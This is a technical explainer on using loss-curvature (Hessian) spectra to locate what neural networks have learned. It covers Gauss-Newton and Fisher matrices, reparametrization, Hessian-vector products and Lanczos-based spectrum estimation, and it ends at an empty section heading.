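# Loss Curvature Spectra as a Tool for Locating What Large Neural Networks Have Learned

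## What loss curvature measures

A neural network is a function with a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that grows as the network's predictions on a set of examples get further from the correct answers. Loss curvature describes how the loss changes near a given setting of the weights, where a tiny step in some directions raises it sharply while a long step in others hardly changes it. LeCun, Denker and Solla used curvature in 1989 to decide which weights a network could do without, and many training methods use it to scale their steps.

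Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks arrive at their outputs, also hope that sorting weight directions by curvature can show where a network stores what it has learned. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on a language model with seven billion weights in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They split its weight matrices into components, ordered the components from steep to flat, and found that the flat ones responded more strongly to memorized text than to other text. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) took a theoretical approach in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Many different weight settings implement the same function, and they proposed that a description of the network without this redundancy would be easier to interpret. Both groups treat curvature as evidence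 about function, and how far that is justified depends on what curvature is.

### Slopes, curvatures and eigenvalues

With a single weight $w$, the loss $L$ is a curve and school calculus is enough. For a small step $d$,

$$L(w+d) \approx L(w) + L'(w)\,d + \tfrac12 L''(w)\,d^2.$$

At a minimum of the loss, the slope $L'$ is zero, so for small steps the second derivative $L''$ determines how fast the loss rises. If $L''=4$, a step of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.02.

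A network has $p$ weights. Its $p$ slopes form a vector, the gradient $\nabla L$. Its second derivatives form a $p \times p$ table, the Hessian $H$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial^2 L/\partial w_i \partial w_j$. The approximation keeps its shape:

$$L(w+d) \approx L(w) + \nabla L^\top d + \tfrac12\, d^\top H d.$$

The curvature of the loss along a direction $v$ of length one is $v^\top H v$. If the Hessian $H$ only rescales $v$, so that $Hv = \lambda v$, then $v$ is an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the curvature along $v$. A Hessian has $p$ eigenvectors at right angles to one another, and their eigenvalues make up its spectrum. A negative eigenvalue means that the loss bends downward in that direction. The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries, so researchers estimate its eigenvalues from its products with chosen vectors, without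 writing out the full matrix.

The approximation is local, and the distance over which it holds varies. Granziol and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Curvature Suite*, moved the weights of an image classifier along its leading eigenvectors. The direction with the largest eigenvalue, 6.88, was the steepest only very close to the starting point; directions with eigenvalues of 2.67 and 2.35 soon became steeper. The approximation can be more reliable for language models late in training. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, took checkpoints of a 150-million-parameter model and continued training from each one on a quadratic approximation of the loss. The approximation made at 90% of training predicted the fall in the true loss to within a tenth for another 8 to 10% of the training budget (the test allowed at most 10%), while the one made at 10% of training failed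 almost at once.

### Four matrices that go by the name of curvature

Papers on curvature do not all compute the Hessian. Write the loss as an average over $n$ examples,

$$L(w) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(x_i;w),\,y_i\big),$$

where $f$ is the network, $x_i$ an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the loss on one example. In a language model $x_i$ is a stretch of text, $y_i$ is the token that follows it, and $f$ outputs one score for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p(y\,|\,x_i)$, and the cross-entropy loss is $\ell = -\log p(y_i\,|\,x_i)$.

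The chain rule splits the Hessian into two parts:

$$H \;=\; \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top A_i J_i}_{G} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\sum_k \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial f_k}\,\nabla^2 f_k(x_i)}_{R}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $J_i$ holds the first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the weights, and $A_i$ holds the second derivatives of $\ell_i$ with respect to the outputs. $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is the Hessian that would result if the network were replaced by its linear approximation in the weights. For the usual losses, which are convex in the outputs, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. The residual part $R$ contains the second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, weighted by the derivative of the loss with respect to each output, and it can have eigenvalues of either sign.

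The Fisher matrix $F$ and the empirical Fisher $\tilde F$ use only first derivatives. With $g_i(y) = \nabla_w \log p(y\,|\,x_i)$,

$$F = \frac1n\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p(\cdot|x_i)}\big[g_i(\hat y)\,g_i(\hat y)^\top\big], \qquad \tilde F = \frac1n\sum_i g_i(y_i)\,g_i(y_i)^\top.$$

The formulas differ only in the label. $F$ averages over labels the model would produce, while $\tilde F$ uses the labels in the data. Despite its name, $\tilde F$ is therefore not a sample estimate of $F$, as *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) emphasizes.

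Martens (2014) showed in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* that $F = G$ whenever the second derivative of the log-probability with respect to the outputs does not depend on the label. Softmax with cross-entropy meets this condition if the softmax counts as part of the loss rather than the network, because $A_i$ is then $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, which depends on the model's probabilities but not on the label. Squared error also meets it if one treats the output as the mean of a normal distribution with unit variance.

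$H = G$ only when $R$ vanishes, which happens when the network fits every example perfectly. Kunstner and colleagues bounded the gap between $H$ and $G$ in terms of the remaining errors. A language model cannot fit every example perfectly, because the same text can continue in several ways. Its errors could still cancel on average if its probabilities matched the true frequencies of the continuations. With enough data, all four matrices would then agree, but no real model matches the frequencies exactly.

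Many studies drop $R$ anyway. Meterez and colleagues did so to keep their quadratic model from predicting an unlimited fall in the loss. Whether the omission matters depends on the purpose. In *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) trained image classifiers with a penalty on the size of the gradient, which brings the Hessian into every update. Without the penalty, networks using either of two similar activation functions, ReLU or GELU, reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Adding it improved the GELU networks and made the ReLU networks worse. Dauphin and colleagues traced the difference to $R$ by showing that switching the relevant second derivatives on for ReLU and off for GELU changed how well the penalty worked.

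### The dataset is part of the measurement

Each of these matrices is an average over a chosen set of examples, so the same model has different spectra for its training text, for computer code and for a list of memorized passages.

Granziol and colleagues saw this in their classifier, where the test loss changed much faster than the training loss along the same leading eigenvectors. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar dependence on the data in a small language model. It uses a measure related to curvature, the local learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the volume of low-loss weight settings shrinks as the loss threshold falls. Two attention heads that continue repeated patterns had almost identical values on the pretraining text. On code, with the weights unchanged,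 one had a clearly higher value, and the examples on which removing that head did the most damage had more punctuation and special characters.

The training data also affect the spectrum. Sagun and colleagues (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, kept an architecture fixed and replaced images of digits with random patterns, which changed the spectrum both before and after training. Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, showed mathematically that the largest eigenvalue in linear networks with squared error grows with the share of examples in the most common class. Their derivation assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions. The relation broke down on raw inputs, so the geometry of the inputs matters at least as much as the labels.

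Averaging over examples can reverse which directions look steepest. Suppose that each of 1,000 memorized examples has a private direction with curvature 100, at right angles to all the others, and that every example also has curvature 1 along one shared direction. For a single example, the private direction has 100 times the curvature of the shared one. In the average over all 1,000, each private direction has curvature 0.1, while the shared direction still has curvature 1. Merullo and colleagues offered this explanation for their result. Earlier work had measured curvature one example at a time and linked memorized examples to high curvature, whereas they averaged over about 20 million tokens and found memorization in the low-curvature directions. The arithmetic shows that the two findings are compatible, but not that real memorized passages have private directions of this kind.

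### One function, two spectra

The smallest network that shows the remaining difficulty has two weights and computes $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$. Train it on one example, with input 1 and target 1, using squared error:

$$L(w_1,w_2) = \tfrac12 (w_1 w_2 - 1)^2.$$

The loss is zero wherever $w_1 w_2 = 1$, and this set of points is a curve, a hyperbola. Differentiating twice gives

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 2w_1w_2 - 1 \\ 2w_1w_2 - 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

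At the point $(1,1)$ all four entries equal 1. The eigenvalues are 2, along the diagonal direction $(1,1)$, and 0, along $(1,-1)$. At $(2,\tfrac12)$ the matrix is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 4.25 and 0. The steep direction is now $(1,4)$. It has turned by about 31 degrees and points mostly along the second weight, where before it weighted both equally. Yet $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1 \times 1$, so the network computes exactly the same function at both points. The larger eigenvalue anywhere on the curve is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, which is the simplest case of a formula that Singh and colleagues proved for two-layer linear networks. At $(10, \tfrac1{10})$ it exceeds 100.

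The zero eigenvalue at $(1,1)$ belongs to the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other, tangent to the hyperbola. This direction is flat because many pairs of weights give the same function, so its flatness is not evidence of stored knowledge or unused capacity. Large models have many such directions. In a transformer's attention head, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, two of the weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the output unchanged. For a head of width 64, this freedom alone gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 flat directions.

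A zero eigenvalue also doesn't guarantee that the weights can move in that direction without affecting the model's performance. The loss $w^4$ has zero curvature at its minimum but still rises on both sides. A direction may also be flat only because the model doesn't use it on the chosen examples.

The eigenvalues and eigenvectors also depend on coordinates, here on how the network divides a product between two factors. Judged by curvature, the two weights matter equally at $(1,1)$, but the second matters more at $(2,\tfrac12)$.

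The choice of matrix also matters away from the minimum. At $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ the Hessian has eigenvalue 0.75 along $(1,-1)$ and −0.25 along $(1,1)$. The Gauss-Newton matrix has eigenvalue 0 along $(1,-1)$ and 0.5 along $(1,1)$, so the two matrices rank these directions in opposite order. Adding a ReLU between the two weights would change nothing here, because a ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. This is therefore a counterexample to Martens's remark that the two matrices coincide for ReLU networks wherever the Hessian exists. In such a network, the residual part is zero for pairs of weights in the same layer, but not for pairs in different layers.

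### Sharp minima and the choice of coordinates

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues made the general version of this argument in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). They were challenging the idea, which goes back to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), that networks that end training in a flat region should do better on unseen data. In a ReLU network, one can multiply the weights entering a hidden layer by any positive number $\alpha$ and divide the weights leaving it by $\alpha$ without changing any output. The Hessian at the new weights is $DHD$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $1/\alpha$ and $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, this takes the matrix at $(1,1)$ to the matrix at $(2,\tfrac12)$. Dinh and colleagues proved that for any minimum with a non-zero Hessian, such rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large, and that in deeper networks it can make many eigenvalues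 large at once. Rewriting the weights in new variables also changes the curvature. They concluded that flatness explains nothing until one specifies the coordinates, though they did not dispute that the flat minima found by ordinary training often generalize well.

The replies narrow the problem but do not remove it. *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) points out that rescaling changes the gradient just as freely as the curvature, so the same objection would count against training by gradient descent. This is a fair defense of using curvature to study training, which takes place in particular coordinates, but it helps less with inferring what a network computes.

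*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) separates the two parts of the argument, since rescaling layers moves to a different point in the same space, while changing variables only renames the same point. For changes of variables, it proposes choosing a matrix $M$ that defines distance between weight settings, then computing the eigenvalues of $M^{-1}H$, where $H$ is the Hessian. These eigenvalues stay the same as long as $M$ is transformed along with the variables. The method does not determine which $M$ to use, and it does not address rescaling.

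To handle symmetries such as rescaling, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, treated all weight settings that a symmetry connects as a single point and measured sharpness in the resulting space. On large vision and language transformers, their measure tracked performance on unseen data more closely than earlier measures. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) takes the same approach and proves links between flatness in the reduced space and generalization. These results are encouraging for using curvature to summarize a whole network. Locating knowledge also requires individual directions to be meaningful, and most work on that problem uses the ordinary weight coordinates.

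Those coordinates are not arbitrary, for two reasons. First, rescaling at a minimum cannot turn a zero eigenvalue into a non-zero one, so it preserves the number of exactly flat directions, though it may change the order of the others. Second, training can steer the weights toward particular minima. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, pushes them toward $(1,1)$, where that sum is smallest among the positive points on the hyperbola. Since the sum is also the top eigenvalue, $(1,1)$ is the flattest of those points. Merullo and colleagues found that image models trained with stronger weight decay typically separated memorized from ordinary examples more sharply along the curvature ordering. What the ordering picks out may therefore depend partly on how the model was trained, as well as on what it learned.

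### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on whether curvature locates what a network has learned.

- **Numerical tests of the estimators** compare approximate eigenvalues with exact ones on models small enough to allow it. They can show that a spectrum is accurate, though not that it means anything.
- **Theory** derives the spectrum from assumptions about the network and data, and can explain why a few eigenvalues stand far above the rest.
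- **Measured spectra** show whether real models have that shape.
- **Tests against known mechanisms** start from a network whose workings researchers have already established and check whether curvature finds the same parts. They come closest to a direct answer, but mostly in small models.
- **Weight edits** remove or alter directions chosen by curvature and record which abilities suffer. They show that a behavior depends on those directions, which is weaker than showing that the directions hold that behavior and nothing else.
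- **Fine-tuning studies** follow a model through further training and ask whether curvature predicts which behaviors the new training destroys.

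## Estimating eigenvalues without storing the matrix

The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has $10^{18}$ entries, which would fill four million terabytes as 32-bit numbers, or two million if only half of the symmetric matrix were stored. A vector with one number per weight takes only four gigabytes, so practical methods work with vectors alone and rely on one operation, the Hessian-vector product $Hv$.

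### Multiplying by the Hessian

The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along $v$:

$$Hv = \frac{\partial}{\partial r}\,\nabla L(w+rv)\Big|_{r=0}.$$

*Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian* (Pearlmutter, 1993) turns this definition into a procedure by taking the program that computes the gradient and differentiating each line with respect to $r$, using the ordinary rules of calculus. The new program returns $Hv$ exactly, up to rounding, with about as much computation as another gradient.

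The two-weight network from the previous section shows how it works. Its error is $e = w_1w_2 - 1$ and its gradient is $(e\,w_2,\; e\,w_1)$. Moving along $v$ changes the error at the rate $\dot e = v_1w_2 + w_1v_2$, so the product rule gives

$$Hv = (\dot e\,w_2 + e\,v_2,\;\; \dot e\,w_1 + e\,v_1).$$

At the point $(2,\tfrac12)$ the error is zero. With $v=(1,0)$, $\dot e$ is $\tfrac12$ and the Hessian-vector product is $(0.25, 1)$, which is the first column of the Hessian found earlier.

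Current software gets the same result by computing the gradient $g$, taking the number $g^\top v$, and differentiating that. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (Podorozhny, 2026) puts the total computation at about two gradients, counting the first. Many practitioners still think these products take too much computation, according to *How to compute Hessian-vector products?* (Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues, 2024), although the theory of automatic differentiation predicts an amount of the same order as for a gradient.

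Language models usually compute attention with fused kernels, GPU routines that avoid writing the full table of attention scores to memory. The common ones cannot be differentiated twice, so *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) used an ordinary attention routine for its curvature measurements. *FlashBoB* (2026) removes this limitation for softmax attention with a routine that can be differentiated twice.

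The alternative needs nothing beyond code that computes gradients. Shift the weights a small distance $\varepsilon$ each way along $v$, compute the gradient at both points, and take the difference:

$$Hv \approx \frac{\nabla L(w+\varepsilon v) - \nabla L(w-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, chose this route because large models are split across many chips. Each chip shifts its own share of the weights, and the two gradient passes then run just as they do in training. They call the resulting products exact, meaning that the method assumes no special structure in the Hessian. Numerically the products are approximations, and for a $v$ of length one Granziol and Juarev bound the error by

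$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{6}\,\big\|\nabla(D_v^3L)\big\| \;+\; O\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}}{\varepsilon}\,\|\nabla L\|\right),$$

where $D_v^3L$ is the third derivative of the loss along $v$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}$ is the relative rounding error of the arithmetic. The first term grows with the step, because the loss is not exactly quadratic. The second grows as the step shrinks, because subtracting two nearly equal gradients leaves mostly rounding error. The best compromise is

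$$\varepsilon^\star \simeq \left(\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}\,\|\nabla L\|}{\|\nabla(D_v^3L)\|}\right)^{1/3},$$

and the error at that step scales as $\varepsilon_{\text{mach}}^{2/3}$. For 32-bit arithmetic, Granziol and Juarev give a best step of $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ and a typical error of $10^{-5}$. For bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, they give a step of about $10^{-1}$ and an error of $10^{-2}$. Both pairs of figures follow from the formula if the gradient and the third-derivative term are about equally large.

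Their own experiments suggest that the gradient and the third-derivative term are not similar in size. On Pythia-160M, an open language model, clear outlier eigenvalues appeared for steps between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, which is below the predicted range. At $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$, the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. If the gradients were computed in 32-bit arithmetic, the formula gives the observed range when the third-derivative term is between a hundred and a hundred thousand times larger than the gradient. Nobody knows that ratio in advance, so each study has to test step sizes on its own model.

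The formula also leaves out an error that Pearlmutter warned about, the loss of digits when a computer adds a tiny number to a much larger one. Near 0.02, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about $2\times10^{-9}$ apart, so a shift of less than half that leaves a weight of this size unchanged. In a model with 160 million weights, a typical component of a unit vector is $8\times10^{-5}$. A step of $10^{-5}$ then shifts a typical weight by $8\times10^{-10}$, which is too little to change it, and this may partly explain why the outliers vanished there. With 120 billion weights, even a step of $10^{-4}$ shifts a typical weight by only $3\times10^{-10}$. Granziol and Juarev used that step on a model of that size, but they tested step sizes only on models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The error may have affected the leading eigenvectors less than the rest if they are concentrated on a small share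 of the weights, since each of those weights then moves further.

Estimating the Hessian from differences of the loss is even less stable than using differences of the gradient. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025) describes a formula that estimates one Hessian entry from four loss values. The formula divides by the square of the step size, so rounding error grows much faster as the step shrinks than it does with gradient differences. The paper's experimental results were sensitive to the step size.

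### The Lanczos algorithm, step by step

Power iteration is the simplest way to get an eigenvalue from these products. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by $H$ and rescales the result to length one. The vector turns toward the eigenvector whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value. Power iteration uses only the latest vector, whereas the Lanczos algorithm combines information from all of them.

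For example, the matrix $H = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1, 0)$ has eigenvalues 10, 1 and 0, and the starting vector $q_1 = (1,1,1)/\sqrt3$ has equal components along all three eigenvectors.

The first product is $Hq_1 = (10,1,0)/\sqrt3$. Its overlap with $q_1$ is the curvature along $q_1$:

$$\alpha_1 = q_1^\top H q_1 = \tfrac{11}{3} \approx 3.67.$$

Subtracting $\alpha_1q_1$ from the product leaves a vector at right angles to $q_1$. Its length is $\beta_1 \approx 4.50$, and rescaling it to length one gives

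$$q_2 = \frac{(19,\,-8,\,-11)}{\sqrt{546}} \approx (0.81,\,-0.34,\,-0.47).$$

The second product is $Hq_2 = (190,-8,0)/\sqrt{546}$, and the curvature along $q_2$ is $\alpha_2 = 3674/546 \approx 6.73$. These numbers go into a small matrix,

$$T_2 = \begin{pmatrix} \alpha_1 & \beta_1 \\ \beta_1 & \alpha_2 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 3.67 & 4.50 \\ 4.50 & 6.73 \end{pmatrix},$$

which describes how $H$ acts within the plane of $q_1$ and $q_2$. Its eigenvalues, which numerical analysts call Ritz values, are about 9.95 and 0.45.

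Two products therefore give a close estimate of the top eigenvalue. Power iteration with the same two products gives 9.91 and no second estimate. The value 0.45 is not close to any eigenvalue, because it combines the eigenvalues 1 and 0. In the original coordinates, the first eigenvector of $T_2$ is $(0.997, 0.058, -0.047)$, close to the true $(1,0,0)$. The second is $(-0.004, 0.669, 0.743)$, a nearly even mixture of the two remaining eigenvectors. A third product would separate them and recover all three eigenvalues exactly.

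The same procedure works for larger matrices. Each step multiplies the newest vector by $H$, subtracts its components along the last two vectors, and rescales the remainder. In exact arithmetic, the remainder is already at right angles to all the earlier vectors because $H$ is symmetric, so the computer can discard them. After $m$ steps, the vectors span the same space as $q_1, Hq_1, \dots, H^{m-1}q_1$ (Chen, 2024, *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions*). Repeated multiplication stretches the components with large eigenvalues, positive or negative, so the method finds the two ends of the spectrum first. Podorozhny used this to estimate the extreme eigenvalues of networks with up to 91 million weights in 96 steps.

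### From one vector to the whole spectrum

$T_2$ also gives an estimate of how many eigenvalues lie near each Ritz value. The squared first components of its eigenvectors are weights that add up to one, here 0.339 for 9.95 and 0.661 for 0.45. Multiplying these weights by three, the dimension of $H$, gives estimates of 1.02 eigenvalues near 9.95 and 1.98 near 0.45, close to the true counts of one and two.

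This worked because the start vector had the same squared overlap with every eigenvector. Nobody knows the eigenvectors of a real network beforehand, but a random start vector, or probe, has equal squared overlap with all of them on average. Podorozhny's derivation uses a probe whose components are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, rescaled to length one. Its expected squared overlap with each eigenvector is exactly $1/p$, where $p$ is the number of weights. Running Lanczos from several such probes and averaging the weighted Ritz values gives an estimate of the whole distribution of eigenvalues. This method, called stochastic Lanczos quadrature, is the standard way to estimate the spectrum of a large network. For example, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *WinQ* to track the spectrum of a language model with a billion weights while training it to run on weights of one to four bits.

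If only the sum of the eigenvalues matters, Hutchinson's estimator is simpler. The sum equals the trace, the total of the diagonal entries. For a vector $z$ of random signs,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[z^\top H z] = \operatorname{tr} H,$$

because the off-diagonal entries cancel on average. The two-weight network at $(1,1)$ has a Hessian whose four entries all equal 1. The probe $(1,1)$ gives 4 and the probe $(1,-1)$ gives 0, and their average is the trace, 2. The same two products also yield the diagonal. Multiplying $z$ and $Hz$ component by component gives $(2,2)$ for the first probe and $(0,0)$ for the second, with average $(1,1)$. Any single probe may be far off, since the off-diagonal entries cancel only over many probes.

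Quadrature and Hutchinson's estimator are closely related, since $p$ times the first Lanczos coefficient $\alpha_1$ is Hutchinson's estimate of the trace from one probe. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) compares them with newer methods. Both methods' errors fall as one over the square root of the number of probes, so halving the error takes four times as many probes. The newer estimators Hutch++ and XTrace reduce the error faster. Quadrature has the advantage that the same runs can be used to estimate any function of the eigenvalues, such as their sum or the sum of their logarithms.

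Large models need surprisingly few probes. Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2021), in *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation*, proved how many probes and steps guarantee a given accuracy. They measured the error as the average distance by which the estimated eigenvalues would have to move to match the true ones. For a matrix with $p$ rows, an error of at most a fraction $t$ of the spectrum's full width, and a chance of failure of at most $\eta$, it is enough to take

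$$\frac{4\,\ln(2p/\eta)}{(p+2)\,t^2}\ \text{ probes (rounded up)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{12}{t}+\frac12\ \text{ steps (rounded up).}$$

With 150 million weights and both $t$ and $\eta$ at one percent, the formula gives one probe and 1,201 steps. The guarantee is weak for finding flat directions, because nearly all of a large model's eigenvalues are much smaller than one percent of the width, and an error of that size could hide the whole tail. With ten steps, the error bound exceeds the full width and is therefore uninformative. The error on real spectra can be much smaller than this worst case, but only tests can show this.

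A single probe is also less informative about outliers than about the bulk. An outlier's position is reliable once its Ritz value has converged, but its estimated count depends on how closely one random vector happens to align with one eigenvector, so an outlier that should count as 1 can easily count as 0.1 or 3. Deep in the tail, each Ritz value represents a large group of eigenvalues, and these random differences average out. Meterez and colleagues found one random probe sufficient for this reason, and used their computation for more steps.

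### Ghost eigenvalues

Rounding errors cause the Lanczos vectors to lose orthogonality. For example, after the algorithm has found the top eigenvector, later vectors would have no component along it in exact arithmetic, but rounding leaves a small one. Each further multiplication by $H$ enlarges this component relative to the others, until the algorithm finds the same eigenvector again and lists a duplicate of its eigenvalue, known as a ghost.

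Ghosts leave the estimated distribution of eigenvalues roughly correct. *A simple stability analysis of the Lanczos algorithm in finite precision arithmetic* (Chen, 2026) gives short, computer-checked proofs of results similar to two earlier ones that explain why. Christopher Paige had shown that the vectors lose orthogonality just as a Ritz value converges to a true eigenvalue, so the loss is a sign of convergence. Anne Greenbaum had shown that the finite-precision run produces the same small matrix $T$ that exact arithmetic would produce for a slightly different problem, with a larger matrix whose eigenvalues sit in tight clusters around the true ones and nearly the right total weight on each cluster. A ghost therefore shares the original eigenvalue's weight rather than adding to it. The proofs don't give usable error bars, because the existing bounds are too loose to apply even to quite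 small matrices.

Ghosts can still cause the same outlier to be counted twice, and each one uses up a step that could have resolved more of the spectrum. Reorthogonalization prevents ghosts by subtracting from each new vector its components along all the earlier ones. This requires storing every vector, so memory grows in proportion to the number of steps.

These errors appear after different numbers of steps in different studies. *HessFormer* (2025), which estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model, could not go past ten steps because ghost eigenvalues appeared. Meterez and colleagues found that the shortcut of subtracting only the last two components lost accuracy at around 100 steps, regardless of arithmetic precision.

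### How far down the spectrum the steps reach

Meterez and colleagues use the rule of thumb that $m$ steps resolve eigenvalues down to about the largest one divided by $m^2$. In the three-by-three example, two steps resolve eigenvalues down to about $10/4 = 2.5$. The eigenvalues 1 and 0 are both below that, and the algorithm did merge them.

The square comes from how quickly a polynomial can change near the ends of an interval. The resolution of Lanczos after $m$ steps depends on polynomials of about degree $m$, which can change over roughly $1/m^2$ of an interval near its ends, but only over about $1/m$ in its middle. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so its small ones lie at an end of the spectrum, while the Hessian's lie in the interior, between the larger positive and negative ones. Meterez and colleagues found wider error bands for the Hessian, which they attribute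 to the need to resolve both ends first, in effect halving the number of steps. If many of the negative eigenvalues are large in magnitude, the polynomial argument suggests that the loss of resolution could be greater than halving the steps would cause.

The rule lets us check claims about flat directions. Li and colleagues counted eigenvalues within $10^{-3}$ of zero as zero, in a model whose largest eigenvalue under 3-bit training was about 6. Resolving $10^{-3}$ in that case takes about 80 steps, or 160 if negative eigenvalues halve the effective number of steps. With fewer steps, the share of eigenvalues counted as zero would depend partly on where the lowest Ritz values fell.

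Two recent measurements differ widely in model size and number of steps. Granziol and Juarev estimated a spectrum for OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. Meterez and colleagues used a model about 800 times smaller and took 120 times as many steps.

| | Granziol and Juarev | Meterez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 120 billion | 150 million |
| Lanczos steps | 10 | 1,200 |
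| Reorthogonalization | none | against all earlier vectors, twice per step |
| Text | WikiText-2, in stretches of 64 tokens | 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 1,024 |
| Smallest resolvable eigenvalue, as a share of the largest | 1/100 | about 1/1,400,000 |
| The same, if negative eigenvalues halve the steps | 1/25 | 1/360,000 |

The ten-step spectrum can show roughly where the largest positive and negative eigenvalues lie. It shows very little about the flat end, where eigenvalues below one percent of the maximum cannot be told apart. Granziol and Juarev saw no obvious numerical artifacts in the spectrum and expected none because there were so few steps. That is reasonable for ghost eigenvalues, but taking so few steps also limits the resolution.

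Much of the difference comes from memory. The 1,200 stored vectors for one checkpoint of the small model took about 750 gigabytes, spread over 16 H100 chips. For a model with 120 billion weights, a single vector of 32-bit numbers takes 480 gigabytes, and 1,200 such vectors would take 576 terabytes.

### Checks on precision and data

Meterez and colleagues tested their procedure on synthetic spectra with known eigenvalues, including two power laws and two shaped like the spectra they had measured. The estimates stayed close to the true values deep into the tail, which is good evidence that 1,200 steps from a single probe can recover such a spectrum. Errors in the Hessian-vector products or in the choice of text need separate tests.

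The two groups reached different conclusions about precision. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy when they stored the Lanczos vectors in a 16-bit format, and gained nothing by going from 32 bits to 64. Granziol and Juarev stored theirs in bfloat16 on Pythia-160M and saw almost no change, apart from slightly broader outliers at a step size near $10^{-3}$. The two groups used different 16-bit formats and also examined different parts of the spectrum. Sixteen bits may well be enough to locate outliers but too few to estimate eigenvalues in a tail a million times smaller.

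Error in the products similarly limits how small an eigenvalue can be resolved. If the largest eigenvalue is 10, then 1,200 steps could in principle reach eigenvalues of about $7\times10^{-6}$. This is below the typical error of $10^{-5}$ for a 32-bit finite difference, so more steps with such products would mostly resolve noise.

Too little text also distorts the spectrum. Each token adds to the Gauss-Newton matrix a term whose rank (its number of non-zero eigenvalues) is at most one less than the vocabulary size. The model of Meterez and colleagues has a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and 168 million weights, including embeddings. With fewer than about 20,000 tokens of text, some of the matrix's eigenvalues would have to be exactly zero, whatever the model had learned. Both groups used far more text than they needed to avoid this problem. Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference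 between 10 million and 100 million tokens, even deep in the tail, and Granziol and Juarev saw no meaningful change on Pythia-160M when they used 30 times as many examples. Both comparisons added more text of the same kind, so they do not test how much the spectrum depends on the choice of text.

### What is cheap and what is expensive

The running time is easy to estimate because nearly all of it is spent computing gradients. Each probe needs one matrix-vector product per step, and each product takes about as long as two gradients. In two timing tests by Granziol and Juarev, the rest of the Lanczos algorithm added less than two percent to the running time. On a model with 32 billion weights, one product took them 22 seconds on eight GPUs, compared with 90 seconds using *HessFormer*.

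The top few eigenvalues therefore take little compute by the standards of training, since ten steps require about as much as twenty gradients over the chosen sample. But *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) calls directly measuring even the largest eigenvalue throughout training prohibitive for large language models. It instead uses critical sharpness, which takes fewer than ten forward passes once the direction of the training update is known, and applies it to models of up to seven billion weights. Critical sharpness is a single number and does not provide eigenvectors.

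A deep spectrum takes far more computation. Meterez and colleagues computed 1,200 products, each over 10 million tokens, for a total of 12 billion tokens. At two gradients per product, one run takes about eight times the computation used to train the model on 3 billion tokens.

Even then, individual eigenvectors deep in the tail cannot be recovered. The 1,200 Ritz values represent 168 million eigenvalues, an average of 140,000 each, so the direction paired with a tail value is a mixture of eigenvectors from its group, as $(-0.004, 0.669, 0.743)$ was in the small example. These mixtures can still describe groups of eigenvectors, and Meterez and colleagues used them to estimate how much of each part of the spectrum lies in each type of layer. But the mixtures cannot identify one flat direction as the place where a model stores one passage. More precise arithmetic would help only a little, because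 a small error in the matrix can rotate an eigenvector a long way when neighboring eigenvalues are almost equal, as they nearly always are in the tail. Researchers who want to edit a model along its flat directions therefore replace the matrix with an approximation whose eigenvectors they can compute directly.

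## Kronecker-factored approximations and how faithful they are

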